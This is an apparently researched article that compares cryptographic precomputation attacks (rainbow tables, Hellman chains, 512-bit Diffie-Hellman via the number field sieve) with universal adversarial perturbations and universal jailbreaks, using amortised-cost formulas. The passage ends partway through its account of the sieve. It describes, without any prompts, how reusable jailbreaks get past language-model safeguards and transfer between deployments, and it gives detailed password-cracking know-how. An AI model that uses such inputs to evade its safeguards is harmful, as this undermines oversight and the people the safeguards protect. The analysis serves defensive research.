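# Precomputation Attacks in Cryptography as Models for Reusable Adversarial Inputs

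## What precomputation attacks and reusable adversarial inputs have in common

In a precomputation attack on a cryptographic system, the attacker does most of the work before any particular target is known, then uses the stored result to break many targets with little further work for each. The best-known examples are rainbow tables, which recover passwords from stolen password files, and the attacks on Diffie-Hellman key exchange that the 2015 Logjam work made widely known. A technical perspective in Communications of the ACM puts both in one class and describes two steps. The attacker first computes a table offline from values that stay fixed, and later uses that same table to break each victim's session quickly.

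Some attacks on machine-learning models resemble precomputation attacks in that someone searches for an input once, and anyone who has it can reuse it. A universal adversarial perturbation is a small fixed change that makes an image classifier mislabel most of the images it is added to. A universal jailbreak is a single input that works on a language model for many different requests the model should refuse. Whether these are the same kind of attack as a rainbow table, or only look like one, depends on what the targets share and how much work each step takes.

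### Password hashes

Systems store a hash of each password instead of the password itself, because anyone who copied a file of plain-text passwords would have them all. A hash function turns an input of variable length into a fixed-length output that looks random. SHA-1, the function LinkedIn used, returns 160 bits, according to *The Cryptographic Implications of the LinkedIn Data Breach* (2017). The functions used for passwords are one-way, meaning that hashing a password is quick but nobody knows a practical way to reverse the hash. At login, the system hashes what the user types and compares the result with the stored hash.

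An attacker who has stolen the file must therefore guess a password, hash it and compare the result with the stored hashes. The US standards body NIST requires systems to salt and hash passwords, and its *Authenticator and Verifier Requirements* says this is meant to make each guess require more computing resources for an attacker who has the file.

If a system only hashes its passwords, the same password always gives the same hash, so an attacker can hash millions of common passwords before a theft and look up the stolen hashes immediately afterwards, as *Passwords* (2020) describes. The method depends on the system computing every hash in the same way. Oechslin's *Making a Faster Cryptanalytic Time-Memory Trade-Off*, which introduced rainbow tables, attributes this uniformity to poor design. A salt, which is a value stored with each password and mixed into its hash, removes it.

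### Diffie-Hellman and the discrete logarithm

Diffie-Hellman key exchange lets two parties agree on a secret over a line that others can read. They first agree in public on a large prime p and a number g, the generator. Alice picks a secret exponent a and sends gᵃ mod p, the remainder when gᵃ is divided by p. Bob picks a secret exponent b and sends gᵇ mod p. Each raises the number they received to their own secret exponent, modulo p, and both get gᵃᵇ mod p, which they use as the basis for encryption.

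With p = 23 and g = 5, suppose Alice picks 6 and Bob picks 15. Alice sends 8, Bob sends 19, and both compute the shared secret, 2. An eavesdropper sees 23, 5, 8 and 19, and could get the secret by finding which power of 5 leaves the remainder 8 when divided by 23. This is the discrete logarithm problem: given p, g and gˣ mod p, find x. Nobody has proved that breaking Diffie-Hellman is as hard as computing discrete logarithms, but computing them remains the best known attack, as Adrian, Bhargavan and colleagues (2019) noted in *Imperfect Forward Secrecy*, the journal version of the Logjam paper.

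For a prime as small as 23, the eavesdropper can write out all 22 powers of 5 and look up any exponent. Making that list is already a precomputation attack. The list works against everyone who uses 23 and 5, however often they change their secret exponents, but not against someone who uses 29. The primes used in practice are hundreds of digits long, so no one could store such a list. For primes that large, the fastest known way to find the exponent on an ordinary computer is the number field sieve. Aaronson's *NSA in P/poly* presents it as the standard tool. Most of the sieve's work depends only on the prime, so an attacker can do that part once and keep the result.

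Cryptographers knew this well before 2015. Adrian and colleagues thought that the people who deployed cryptosystems had overlooked it, and that textbooks could mislead by describing the algorithms as if they were meant to compute a single logarithm. Developers also had a reason to share primes, since suitable ones are burdensome to generate and published ones were available.

### Classifiers, language models and their safeguards

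An image classifier is a program, now usually a neural network, that takes an image's pixels and returns a label such as "dog" or "bus". An adversarial example is an image that someone has altered, often too slightly for a person to notice, so that the classifier mislabels it. Ordinarily, the attacker computes the alteration for one image. *Universal adversarial perturbations* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues, 2016) stressed that the attacker must then solve a new optimisation problem from scratch for the next image, with full knowledge of the model. With a universal perturbation, the attacker only has to add the same pattern of pixel changes to the next image. The attack will fail on some images, and researchers report the fooling rate, the share of images whose predicted label changes.

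A language model is a neural network that produces text in reply to text. Companies that build chatbots and other products on these models train them to refuse certain requests, such as requests for help with a weapon. Many also filter the model's inputs and outputs. A jailbreak is an input that gets past these safeguards, so that the model answers a request it should have refused. Some jailbreaks work for only one request, while others work for a wide range. Researchers have no common standard for how many requests a jailbreak must cover to count as universal, so a figure from one study means little without the threshold it used.

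Success is also harder to establish for attacks on language models than in cryptography. Anyone can check a recovered password by hashing it, or a discrete logarithm by raising g to that power. A change in a classifier's label is just as easy to check. But a judge has to decide whether a language model's answer really provides what was requested.

### What the attacker pays

Five quantities are enough to compare these attacks. P is the one-time work done before attacking any particular target, and q is the further work that each target then needs. Attacking one target without precomputation takes work c. The number of targets is n, and the success rate s is the share of targets that the attack breaks.

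An attack on n targets costs P + nq in all and succeeds sn times. Dividing the first by the second gives the amortised cost, the cost per successful attack:

(P/n + q)/s

As n grows, P/n shrinks towards nothing and the cost approaches q/s. If success is certain, so that s = 1, precomputation becomes cheaper than direct attack once P + nq is less than nc. The break-even number of targets is therefore

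P/(c − q)

and it exists only if q is smaller than c.

In a hypothetical case where P is 1,000 hours of computing, q is 1 hour and c is 11 hours, the attacker breaks even at 1,000/(11 − 1) = 100 targets. With 10 targets, the attacker spends an average of 101 hours on each, far more than the 11 hours a direct attack takes, but with 1,000 targets the average falls to 2 hours.

Suppose that the reusable attack works only half the time while the direct attack always works. With 1,000 targets, each success takes an average of 4 hours. The break-even number becomes P/(sc − q), or 1,000/4.5, so the attacker needs 223 targets instead of 100. If the success rate fell below one in eleven, sc would be less than q and no number of targets would make the precomputation worthwhile. The success rate also matters in cryptography, because table methods can fail too. Oechslin described his own as probabilistic,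 with a success rate that depends on the time and memory the attacker allows.

The break-even formula counts work but ignores storage, which can limit a table. *The Discrete-Logarithm Problem with Preprocessing* (Corrigan-Gibbs and Kogan, 2017) does account for storage. One of the quantities it studies is the length in bits of the "advice" string that the precomputation produces about one specific group (the set of numbers in which the exchange takes place). The formula also assumes that n direct attacks take n times as much work as one. This overstates the work for a file of unsalted hashes, since an attacker without any table can hash a guess once and compare it with every entry.

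When an attacker does the work can matter more than the total amount of work. If a target in the invented example were to disappear after two hours, an 11-hour direct attack would finish too late but the 1-hour attack would still work, so an attacker might spend the 1,000 hours of precomputation on a single valuable target. Other people can also benefit from the precomputation, P, without repeating it. Someone who downloads a finished table or copies a jailbreak from a forum does only the per-target work, q.

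### Three questions for each attack

The comparison between cryptography and machine learning depends on three questions: what is identical across the targets, what work the attacker does only once, and how many targets the result can then be used against. The table gives initial answers to the first two and lists the work that remains.

| Target | Identical across targets | Paid once (P) | Paid for each target (q) | Direct attack (c) |
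|---|---|---|---|---|
| Password hash | The hash function, with no salt | Hashing guesses and storing a table | Searching the table | Guessing until a hash matches |
| Key exchange | The prime p | The stages of the number field sieve that depend only on p | The last stage, for one logarithm | The whole sieve, for one logarithm |
| Image | The classifier | Searching for one perturbation | Adding it to the image | Solving an optimisation problem for that image |
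| Request to a language model | The model and its safeguards | Searching for a universal jailbreak | Combining it with the request and sending it | Searching for a jailbreak for that request |

The third question has no general answer, so each case requires a count of the servers that use a given prime, the images whose labels change, or the requests that a model answers.

A precomputation attack requires both a shared component and a method whose most computationally intensive part depends on that component alone. Many websites run Diffie-Hellman on the same standard elliptic curve, P-256. This shared curve plays the same role as a shared prime, but in a different mathematical setting from arithmetic modulo a prime. According to the perspective in Communications of the ACM, no practical precomputation attack on elliptic-curve Diffie-Hellman is known.

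In cryptography, two servers either use the same prime or they do not. It is less clear whether two machine learning systems count as identical, because products built on the same language model may have different standing instructions, further training on different data or different filters. A jailbreak found on one product might therefore work on another every time, sometimes or never. Only experiments can show which, and so determine s in the cost formula.

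### Reuse across targets and reuse across components

Reuse can mean applying the same precomputation or input to many targets that share a component, such as hashes made by one function, key exchanges under one prime, or images or requests given to one model. It can also mean applying it across different components, such as a second prime or a second model. Published claims about "universal" attacks sometimes cover both meanings. In machine learning, an adversarial input is usually said to transfer when it succeeds on a model other than the one it was made for.

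Researchers discovered the two properties separately while studying image classifiers. Tsuzuku (2019), in *On the Structural Sensitivity of Deep Convolutional Networks*, credits Szegedy and colleagues with observing that perturbations carry over between classifiers, and Goodfellow and colleagues with discovering that some carry over between inputs. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found both properties in the same perturbations and called them "doubly universal", though they qualified the claim about other networks with "to some extent".

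The precomputation in the cryptographic attacks can be reused only across targets. Stored logarithms for one prime do not help with another, so Adrian and colleagues ran a separate computation for each of the two primes they attacked. In the invented example, if the 1,000 targets were spread evenly over ten primes, the attacker would spend P ten times and gain nothing over direct attack. Suppose instead that the targets were images divided evenly among ten classifiers, and that a perturbation made for one classifier always worked on that classifier and worked half the time on the other nine. The attacker would spend P once and 2,000 hours in all, and would succeed 550 times, at about 3.6 hours per success. In this respect a reusable adversarial input could be worse for defenders than a rainbow table, because giving every deployment a different model might not stop it. How often inputs transfer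 between models in practice is therefore as important as how many targets they cover on one model.

### Earlier comparisons

The nearest published comparison is a blog post from the security company Sophos. In *Locking it down*, Vörös (2025) argued that because many organisations deploy the same few language models with little change, attackers can find jailbreaks that are "precomputed once and reused across many deployments", and likened this to the use of rainbow tables against passwords. Vörös used the comparison to introduce a defence, "LLM salting", which alters a model's internal representation of refusal so that old jailbreaks stop working. The post does not discuss how much work an attack takes, or mention Diffie-Hellman, where attackers target a shared number, arguably a closer parallel to a shared model. Its test results come from Sophos testing its own defence. Sophos' *Getting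 salty with LLMs* (2025) had earlier announced a conference talk on the same work, titled "LLM Salting: From Rainbow Tables to Jailbreaks".

Other papers have borrowed parts of the analogy. *Jailbreaking and Mitigation of Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2024), a survey since updated, repeats the rainbow-table comparison in one sentence and credits Sophos with the defence. *From Similarity to Vulnerability* (2026) uses a salt for a different purpose. It studies caches that save computation by returning an old answer when a new question is similar enough, and tests a secret salt against attackers who craft questions to match the wrong entry.

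There appears to be no extended comparison of how much work the two families of attack take and how many targets they reach. The evidence for such a comparison is split between research in cryptanalysis and internet measurement, which covers hashes and primes, and research in adversarial machine learning, which covers classifiers and language models.

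## Mathematical analysis: what a stored table can and cannot save

Suppose a password has N possible values and a system hashes every password with the same unsalted function. An attacker who steals the hashes and then searches every possible password needs almost no memory, but the search takes up to N steps for each target. An attacker who builds a full table before the theft does N steps only once, and then needs a single lookup among N stored entries for each target.

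Such a table soon becomes too large to keep. Avoine, Junod and Oechslin (2005), in *Time-Memory Trade-Offs*, worked through an example with N = 80.6 billion, about the number of passwords made of up to seven capital letters and digits. At eight bytes an entry, a full table for that set takes up 645 gigabytes, and allowing an eighth character makes it 36 times as large.

In 1980 Martin Hellman published a method between these extremes, called a time-memory tradeoff. The attacker stores part of a precomputed search, using less memory than a full table and less time than a fresh search. Hellman meant it for finding a cipher's key when the attacker knows a message and its encrypted form. It also works on passwords because, as Oechslin pointed out, many operating systems hashed a password by using it as the key to encrypt a fixed text. Below, "key" means whatever the attacker wants to recover,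 including a password.

### Hellman's chains

The method needs a reduction function, which turns a hash into a key by a fixed, arbitrary rule, such as taking the last few digits of the hash. The function does not reverse the hash. Hashing a key and then reducing the result gives another key, and repeating this from any starting key produces a chain. The attacker builds m chains of t keys each and stores only the first and last key of each chain.

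To look up a stolen hash, the attacker reduces it to a key and checks whether that key is one of the stored endpoints. If it is not, the attacker hashes and reduces again and checks the new key, up to t times. A match suggests that the stolen hash is in that endpoint's chain. The attacker then recomputes the chain from its stored starting key until the stolen hash appears. The key that produced that hash is the password. Each stored pair represents t keys, which saves memory but adds steps at lookup.

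A match can also be a false alarm. There are more possible hashes than keys, so the reduction function sometimes maps two different hashes to the same key. The chain that starts from the stolen hash can therefore merge with a stored chain and end at the same endpoint, although the stored chain does not contain the password. The attacker discovers this only by recomputing the stored chain.

Hellman estimated that false alarms would add at most 50% to the expected work, but Avoine and colleagues calculated an increase of 125% for Windows passwords. Hellman assumed that the attacker recomputes the new chain from its beginning before every check. An attacker who continues from the last key does much less ordinary work, but each false alarm takes as much work as before, so false alarms add a larger percentage. Avoine and colleagues proposed storing one extra bit for each chain, taken from the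 key at a chosen position. If two chains merge after that position, the bits differ half the time, and when they do, the attacker can dismiss the match without recomputing the chain. In their example, this took 0.89% more memory and cut the lookup time by 10.99%.

Merging also wastes precomputation. Once two chains in a table reach the same key, they are identical from there on, and the second adds nothing new. This limits how large a table can usefully become. Suppose a table already holds about mt different keys and the attacker adds another chain of t keys. Each new key has a chance of about mt/N of being in the table already, so the expected number of such hits along the chain is mt²/N. When this number is small, most new chains are useful. When it reaches 1, a new chain is more likely than not to merge with an old one, so the attacker stops at

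mt² = N

A table of that size covers only about mt = N/t keys, so the attacker needs about t tables to cover all N. Each table has its own reduction function, so chains from different tables that reach the same key go on to different keys instead of merging.

The costs follow from these choices. With m stored pairs in each of t tables, the memory M is mt. A lookup takes up to t steps in each of t tables, so the per-target time T, which is the q of the cost formula counted in steps, is t². Since mt² = N, the memory is also N/t, and therefore

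TM² = N²

Doubling the memory cuts the time to a quarter. If the attacker makes time and memory equal, t and m both come to N^(1/3), and

T = M = N^(2/3)

The one-time work P is the number of keys in all the chains. There are t tables, each with m chains of t keys, so P = mt², which again equals N. The attacker does as much work as one full search but can reuse the tables for every later target.

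For the 80.6 billion passwords, this means about 4,320 tables, each with 4,320 chains of 4,320 keys. The attacker stores 18.7 million pairs, which take about 149 megabytes at Oechslin's eight bytes per pair. A lookup takes up to 18.7 million steps instead of 80.6 billion, not counting false alarms.

These figures ignore the merges that happen before the attacker stops. Hellman's formula for the success rate, which Oechslin reproduces, accounts for these merges. When mt² = N, the formula implies that at least 80% of the places in a table hold distinct keys and that t tables together recover at least 55% of all keys. Doubling the number of tables raises the share of keys recovered to at least 80%, but also doubles the precomputation, memory and lookup time.

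### Distinguished points and rainbow chains

Hellman's method can be slower in practice than its step count suggests. After every step the attacker has to check a key against the stored endpoints, and if the table is on a disk, the check can take much longer than the hash. In 1982 Ronald Rivest suggested ending chains only at distinguished points, which are keys with an easily recognised property. If the property is that the first ten bits are zero, about one key in 1,024 has it, and chains average about 1,024 keys. During a lookup the attacker checks the table only after reaching a distinguished point, which reduces the number of checks by a factor of about t.

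Distinguished points also make merges and loops easy to find, because merged chains end at the same point and looping chains never reach an endpoint. Their drawback is that chains vary in length. Longer chains have more chances to merge, so an attacker who removes merged chains loses mostly long ones. In an experiment with 16 million chains averaging 4,666 keys, Oechslin removed all the merges, keeping the longest chain from each merge. Only 2% of the chains remained, averaging 386 keys.

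Rainbow chains, which Oechslin introduced in 2003, all have the same length and use a different reduction function at each step. If each chain is a row of a table, the keys in column 1 all go through the first function, those in column 2 through the second, and so on. Two chains that reach the same key in the same column merge, because the same functions follow. If they reach it in different columns, different functions follow and the chains separate. With t columns, only about one collision in t causes a merge. No chain can loop, because no function occurs twice.

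One rainbow table can replace t of Hellman's tables, with the same memory and about the same success rate. It has mt chains of t keys, and each column, with its mt keys and its own reduction function, behaves like one of Hellman's smaller tables.

Lookup takes about half as many steps. The attacker does not know which column the password is in and has to try each in turn, starting from the right. If the password is in the last column but one, a single reduction leads from the stolen hash to the endpoint. If it is one column further left, the attacker needs two steps, and so on up to t − 1 steps for the first column. Trying every column takes

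1 + 2 + … + (t − 1) = t(t − 1)/2

steps, against t² for t separate tables. With Oechslin's chains of 4,666 keys, that is 10.9 million steps instead of 21.8 million. The saving is often larger, because the attacker makes the shortest attempts first and may find the password before reaching the long ones.

A single rainbow table cannot cover every key, however long the attacker works on it. Avoine and colleagues analyzed the largest table without merges, which an attacker builds by starting a chain from each of the N keys and keeping only one chain from each group that merges. About 2N/(t + 2) chains remain. With this table, the attacker can recover about 86% of the keys (1 − e⁻²), a figure that hardly depends on N or t. Recovering 99.9% takes four such tables.

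A high success rate also requires more precomputation than Hellman's derivation suggests, in practice several times N. Oechslin's tables for a 99.9% success rate took about ten times as much work as hashing every password once. He estimated that a 90% success rate would have reduced this to three times.

### One lookup in a toy table

In this example the keys are the numbers from 0 to 99, and the hash of a key is the remainder when its cube is divided by 983. This function is not secure, but anyone can check it with a calculator. Each chain has four keys. The first reduction function adds 1 to the hash and keeps the last two digits, and the second and third do the same with 2 and 3. For instance, key 12 has the hash 745. Adding 1 gives 746, so the next key is 46.

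| Column 1 (stored) | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 (stored) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 46 | 21 | 17 |
| 21 | 15 | 28 | 29 |
| 47 | 9 | 31 | 4 |

The attacker keeps only the first and last columns. Key 21, whose hash is 414, occurs in column 3 of the first chain and column 1 of the second. The third reduction function turns 414 into 17, and the first function turns it into 15, so the chains do not merge.

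Suppose the stolen hash is 426. The attacker first tries column 3. Adding 3 gives 429, so the endpoint would be 29. The table contains 29, with the starting key 21. The attacker recomputes that chain and finds 28 in column 3, but the hash of 28 is 326. This is a false alarm, caused by 426 and 326 ending in the same two digits.

The attacker next tries column 2. Adding 2 to 426 gives 428, so the next key would be 28. Its hash is 326, and adding 3 gives 329, which leads to the endpoint 29 again. This time the attacker recomputes the chain as far as column 2 and finds 15. The hash of 15 is 426, so the password is 15.

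If the stolen hash is 159, all three attempts fail because they lead to 62, 94 and 83, none of which is a stored endpoint. The attacker has taken 1 + 2 + 3 = 6 steps, which is t(t − 1)/2 for t = 4. The password was 50, a key in none of the chains. This table can recover only eight of the 100 keys, so an attacker would need many more chains for a useful success rate.

### Precomputation against batching

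The break-even point for a rainbow table, P/(c − q), is about 20 targets if P is 10N, as it is for Oechslin's tables. A full search finds the password after N/2 steps on average, so c is N/2, and q is tiny by comparison.

Precomputation saves no work, however, against a single file of unsalted hashes that the attacker already has. The attacker can use batching, which means comparing each hashed guess with every entry at once. With a good index, the comparison takes little longer for a million hashes than for one, so attacking the whole file takes N steps. Building a table that covers the same passwords takes at least N steps, and the attacker still has to look up every hash.

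With enough hashes, batching is quicker even for an attacker who already has the table. In Hellman's balanced case, n lookups take nN^(2/3) steps, which is more than N once n exceeds N^(1/3). For the 80.6 billion passwords, that happens at 4,320 hashes. Oechslin measured an average of 7.4 million hash calculations per password with his rainbow tables, which raises the crossover to about 11,000 hashes. More memory would raise it further. Openwall, the project behind the password cracker John the Ripper, noted in a presentation that with a very large number of unsalted hashes, it may be quicker to skip the rainbow tables and compare each guess with all the hashes.

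A table mainly makes the attack faster once the target appears. This speed matters most when the attacker wants one particular password, such as an administrator's, or has to use it before someone changes it. The attacker can also reuse the table on another password file found a year later, if the system that produced the file uses the same hash function without a salt.

### Why a salt defeats the table

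Each salt in effect gives a different hash function. Chains the attacker built for one salt are therefore useless against a password hashed with another, just as logarithms for one prime are useless for another.

A salt of k bits has 2ᵏ possible values, so an attacker needs 2ᵏ sets of tables to cover them all. A 12-bit salt requires 4,096 sets. Oechslin's tables took up 1.4 gigabytes, so 4,096 sets of that size would need about 5.7 terabytes, which fits on ordinary disks today. The precomputation would also take 4,096 times as long, which is slow but possible for a small enough set of passwords. A 128-bit salt has 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible values, and no attacker could prepare for more than a negligible fraction of them.

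The precomputation work rises by a factor of *up to* 2ᵏ because an attacker does not have to cover every salt. Preparing for half of them takes half as much work and works on about half the targets. If a system gives every user the same salt, the attacker can build one set of tables as soon as that salt is known. In the formula, the attacker spreads P over the n targets that have the same salt, and with long random salts n is almost always one.

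Salts also stop batching, because the attacker can compare a hashed guess only with passwords that have the same salt. A full search of a million passwords, each with a different salt, takes a million times N steps instead of N. A 12-bit salt has only 4,096 possible values, so many users in a large file must share salts, and a full search takes at most 4,096N steps.

However, a salt does not slow the search for one password. The attacker reads the salt from the stolen file and starts guessing, and the direct search takes the same work c as it would without a salt.

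### Limits on any precomputation

Building separate tables for each salt is the obvious response to salting, but an attacker might find a cleverer one. Perhaps some other computation could produce stored data that help with every salt at once. Dodis, Guo and Katz, in *Fixing Cracks in the Concrete*, proved a limit on how much any such data can help. In their model, the attacker may do unlimited precomputation and keep S bits of the result in any form. The attacker then receives a random salt and the hash of a random key, and may compute the hash function T more times. With K possible salts and N possible keys, the probability of finding the key is at most of the order of

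ST/(KN) + (T log N)/N

Apart from the logarithm, the second term is what an attacker could achieve by guessing without stored data. The first term limits what stored data can add, and the salt divides it by K. If the salt is as long as the key, K equals N, and the first term is at most T/N when S is at most N, so the attacker gains essentially nothing from precomputation. The best attack that Dodis and colleagues knew of was the obvious one of dividing the memory equally among K sets of rainbow tables. Their bound matches this attack, up to logarithms and constants, when ST² is less than KN.

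The proof uses a successful attacker to compress a random function, which no encoding can shorten on average. Suppose an attacker with S bits of stored data could recover a large share of keys. Someone could then write down the function by recording those S bits and, for many of the recoverable keys, listing only the hashes without stating which key each belongs to. A reader could run the attacker on each hash to find its key. Each omitted key saves some space, but the total saving cannot exceed S bits, since otherwise the random function would have been compressed. The attacker's running time T limits the saving because the attacker computes other hashes as it runs. The encoding has to supply those hashes, so it can omit only about one recoverable key in T.

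The bound depends on the random-oracle model, which treats the hash function as a list of independent random values that the attacker can learn only by computing them. The bound counts only hash computations and assumes that every key is equally likely. In practice, people choose some passwords far more often than others, so guessing works much better than the second term suggests. Dodis, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *How to Simulate Random Oracles with Auxiliary Input*, called the ordinary random-oracle model "overly optimistic" about attackers who start with stored information. The version that Unruh proposed in 2007 corrects for this by giving the attacker S bits of advice. But a weakness in a particular hash function could still allow an attack that the model excludes.

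For unsalted hashes, K is 1, and the bound does not rule out an improvement on Hellman's method. If S and T are equal, it rules out a high success rate only when both are well below N^(1/2), ignoring logarithms. For 80.6 billion passwords, N^(1/2) is about 284,000, while Hellman's method needs S and T to be 18.7 million each.

Hellman's analysis assumes that the hash function behaves like a random one, and some functions do not. According to Avoine and colleagues, Amos Fiat and Moni Naor showed in 1991 that Hellman's tradeoff cannot invert some sound one-way functions. Fiat and Naor also devised a variant that provably works on any function, though Oechslin says it is less efficient.

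### Discrete logarithms with preprocessing

A similar use of chains works better on discrete logarithms. Corrigan-Gibbs and Kogan credit the method to several research groups, including Daniel Bernstein and Tanja Lange in 2013. Here N is the number of elements in the mathematical group. To find x from gˣ, the attacker starts a walk at gˣ and multiplies by a power of g at each step. A hash of the current element determines the power, so the attacker knows how much each step adds to the exponent.

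Before the target appears, the attacker makes about N^(1/3) walks of about N^(1/3) steps each and stores the exponent of every endpoint. When the new walk meets one of the old ones, it follows the same path to that walk's endpoint. The attacker looks up the endpoint's exponent and subtracts the total that the new walk has added to get x.

When chains in a password table merge, the table covers fewer keys, and the attacker can recover only the keys it covers. In a discrete-logarithm attack, the attacker finds the answer when a new walk merges with a stored one, so the stored walks do not have to cover the whole group. They pass through about N^(2/3) elements, so each new step has a chance of about N^(−1/3) of landing on one, and about N^(1/3) steps are enough. Time and memory both fall to N^(1/3), compared with N^(2/3) for Hellman's tables. The previously known versions of this attack relied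 on a truly random hash function to choose the steps. *A Fully-Constructive Discrete-Logarithm Preprocessing Algorithm with an Optimal Time-Space Tradeoff* (Rotem and Segev, 2022) gives a version that does not need this assumption.

Corrigan-Gibbs and Kogan proved that no generic algorithm can do substantially better. A generic algorithm works in any group because it only combines elements and doesn't use how they are represented. If such an algorithm stores S bits, takes time T for each target and succeeds with probability ε in a group of prime order N, then ST² must be at least on the order of εN, up to logarithmic factors. The proof applies the compression idea from the salting bound to the labels of the group's elements.

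They also bounded the precomputation time. PT + T² must be at least of the order of εN, so an attacker who wants to compute each logarithm in time N^(1/3) must first do about N^(2/3) work. For a 256-bit elliptic curve such as P-256, this reduces the time per target from about 2¹²⁸ to about 2⁸⁵. The precomputation takes about 2¹⁷¹ steps, far more than a direct attack on one target, and neither is practical. Ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, precomputation would save time overall only after about seven trillion logarithms, compared with attacking each target separately.

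This bound applies to elliptic curves in practice because the best known attacks on the standard curves are generic. It does not cover the number field sieve, which uses the fact that the group elements are integers, some of which factor into small primes. An attacker can therefore do useful precomputation for a shared Diffie-Hellman prime at sizes where a generic method would be infeasible.

### What a bound for adversarial inputs would need

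These results do not set a minimum on the work needed to find a universal adversarial perturbation or a universal jailbreak. Their proofs require a target with no structure that the attacker can exploit, either a random function or a group whose elements are only labels. A trained classifier has a great deal of structure. It responds similarly to similar images, and an attacker with a copy of it can calculate how a small change to each pixel would alter the result. A generic bound does not cover attacks that use such structure, just as it does not cover the number field sieve.

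The bounds also apply mainly to quantities that matter little for a universal perturbation. The salting theorem bounds S and T while allowing unlimited precomputation. A perturbation is no larger than an image, and adding it to another image takes almost no time, so S and T are already small. The quantity worth bounding is P, the least number of model evaluations an attacker needs to find a perturbation that reaches a given fooling rate.

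A hash collision, a pair of inputs with the same hash, is a closer mathematical parallel. Finding a collision in a random function with N possible outputs takes about N^(1/2) computations. As Dodis and colleagues noted, an attacker who finds one in advance can store it in very little space and produce it again without further computation. Almost all the computation is therefore in P, as it is for a universal perturbation. Salting helps here too, because S bits of storage can hold collisions for at most about S of the K salts, and the attacker has to search again for any other salt.

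The minimum of about N^(1/2) for collisions comes from assuming random outputs. A similar proof for classifiers or language models would first have to state what the attacker cannot know or use about the model. That assumption would have to allow for the similarities between images, or between requests, that make one input work on many of them.

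## Implemented attacks: Windows passwords in 2003 and 512-bit Diffie-Hellman in 2015

### Oechslin's test on Windows passwords

Oechslin tested rainbow tables on the LanManager hash, an old password hash that every version of Microsoft Windows still supported in 2003 for compatibility with older machines. Windows splits a password of up to 14 characters into two halves of seven and converts lowercase letters to uppercase. It then uses each half as a key to encrypt a fixed text with the DES cipher, and stores the two results side by side without adding a salt.

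Cutting the password in two makes the attack possible. A 14-character password of letters and digits has about 2⁸³ possible values, far too many to search or tabulate. But an attacker can work on each half separately, and a half has at most seven characters, with 36 options for each. This gives the 80.6 billion possibilities of the earlier example, which Oechslin rounded up to 2³⁷. The same table works for both halves because the system treats them identically.

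Oechslin built one rainbow table of 38,223,872 chains, each 4,666 keys long. For comparison, he built 4,666 tables of the older kind, each with 8,192 chains and distinguished points as endpoints, so that both methods stored the same number of chains. He then tried to recover 500 random passwords with each method, on a workstation with a 1.5 GHz processor and 500 megabytes of memory.

| Average per password | Older tables | Rainbow table |
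|---|---|---|
| Share recovered | 75.8% | 78.8% |
| Hash operations | 67.2 million | 9.34 million |
| False alarms | 5,792 | 2,271 |
| Hash operations per false alarm | 9,607 | 2,540 |
| Time | 96.1 seconds | 12.9 seconds |

Both methods recovered about as many passwords as Oechslin had predicted (75.5% and 77.5%), but the rainbow table took about a seventh as much work. The arrangement of the chains explains only a factor of two. The rest comes from false alarms, which are rarer with rainbow chains and quicker to dismiss. Because all rainbow chains have the same length, the attacker knows which column the password should be in and can stop recomputing there. Chains that end in distinguished points vary in length, so the attacker has to recompute the whole chain.

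False alarms still took much of the time. When a password is not in the table, trying every column takes 10.9 million steps, but Oechslin measured 18.9 million. The other 8 million were spent on false alarms.

The 78.8% success rate applies to a single half of a password. For a password longer than seven characters, the attacker needs both halves, and would get both only about 62% of the time if the two were independent. Oechslin therefore built a larger set of five tables, with 35 million chains each, designed to recover 99.9% of halves. The set took up 1.4 gigabytes, or two CD-ROMs. With it he recovered all 500 test passwords in an average of 13.6 seconds each, against 101 seconds with the older method. This result is consistent with the 99.9% design but doesn't confirm it, since a true rate of 99.5% would also produce 500 successes in a row about 8% of the time.

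The 13.6 seconds came from searching one table at a time, which takes an average of 11.8 million hash operations. Trying the last column of all five tables, then the next column of all five, and so on, takes an average of only 7.4 million. But that search took 66.3 seconds, because the five tables did not fit in the workstation's memory together and switching between them required constant disk reads. Counting only hash operations in the per-target work q can therefore be misleading when memory is short.

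### When the table pays for itself

Building the single rainbow table takes 38,223,872 × 4,666 hash operations, so P is about 178 billion, or 2.2 times the number of possible keys. Each lookup then takes 9.34 million hash operations, which is q. A direct search goes through half the keys on average, so c is 40.3 billion. At the 700,000 hashes a second that Oechslin gave for his experiments, one machine would need about three days for the precomputation, 16 hours for a direct search and 13 seconds for a lookup.

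If the table never missed, the break-even number P/(c − q) would be 4.4, and precomputation would become cheaper at the fifth password. Allowing for misses gives

P/(sc − q) = 178/(0.788 × 40.3 − 0.009) ≈ 5.6

in billions of operations, so the attacker comes out ahead at the sixth password. The result is the same if the attacker follows every miss with a direct search, because the table then saves that search only 78.8% of the time.

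A count of 80.6 billion keys is better than Oechslin's rounded figure of 2³⁷ because it reproduces his predicted coverage of 77.5%, whereas a table of this size would cover only about 63% of 2³⁷ keys. Using 2³⁷ would raise c to 68.7 billion and move the break-even point to the fourth password.

The five tables for 99.9% success took 4.6 times as much precomputation, so they break even later, at about 20 passwords. All these figures assume that the attacker gets the hashes one at a time and cannot batch them.

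### New tables in 2026

In January 2026 Mandiant, a security company owned by Google, released rainbow tables for Net-NTLMv1, an old Windows protocol for logging in over a network. Losby (2026), in *Closing the Door on Net-NTLMv1*, wrote that Mandiant's consultants still found the protocol in use, more than two decades after researchers showed it was insecure. With the tables, anyone can recover keys in under 12 hours on consumer hardware costing less than $600. Previously, according to Losby, people often had to buy expensive equipment or send sensitive data to an outside service.

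In this protocol the server sends a number called a challenge. The user's computer encrypts it with DES, using pieces of the password hash as keys, and returns the result. A random challenge would prevent precomputation much as a salt does, but only if the attacker cannot choose it. An attacker who poses as the server can send the same challenge every time, and Mandiant computed its tables for one such fixed value. The tables do not work when the two computers use a security extension that mixes in a random value from the user's computer.

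The tables also show how much this kind of attack has grown since 2003. A DES key has 2⁵⁶ possible values, about 900,000 times as many as half a LanManager password. Covering most of them takes at least that many encryptions, which would have taken Oechslin's workstation some 3,000 years. Google did this computation once, and anyone who downloads the tables can use them. A long password doesn't protect against the attack, because the attacker recovers the password's hash directly and can use it without knowing the password.

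Mandiant said it released the tables so that security staff could demonstrate the weakness and persuade their organisations to switch the protocol off. It also said, based on its own consulting work, that the protocol is still in use. This is good evidence that such tables still have targets, but Mandiant gave no count of affected networks.

### How the number field sieve works

A table of chains would be impractical for a 512-bit prime, since the number of possible exponents has more than 150 digits. The number field sieve avoids searching through them by using the fact that logarithms turn multiplication into addition. An attacker who knows the logarithms of the small primes can work out the logarithm of any product of small primes, called a smooth number.
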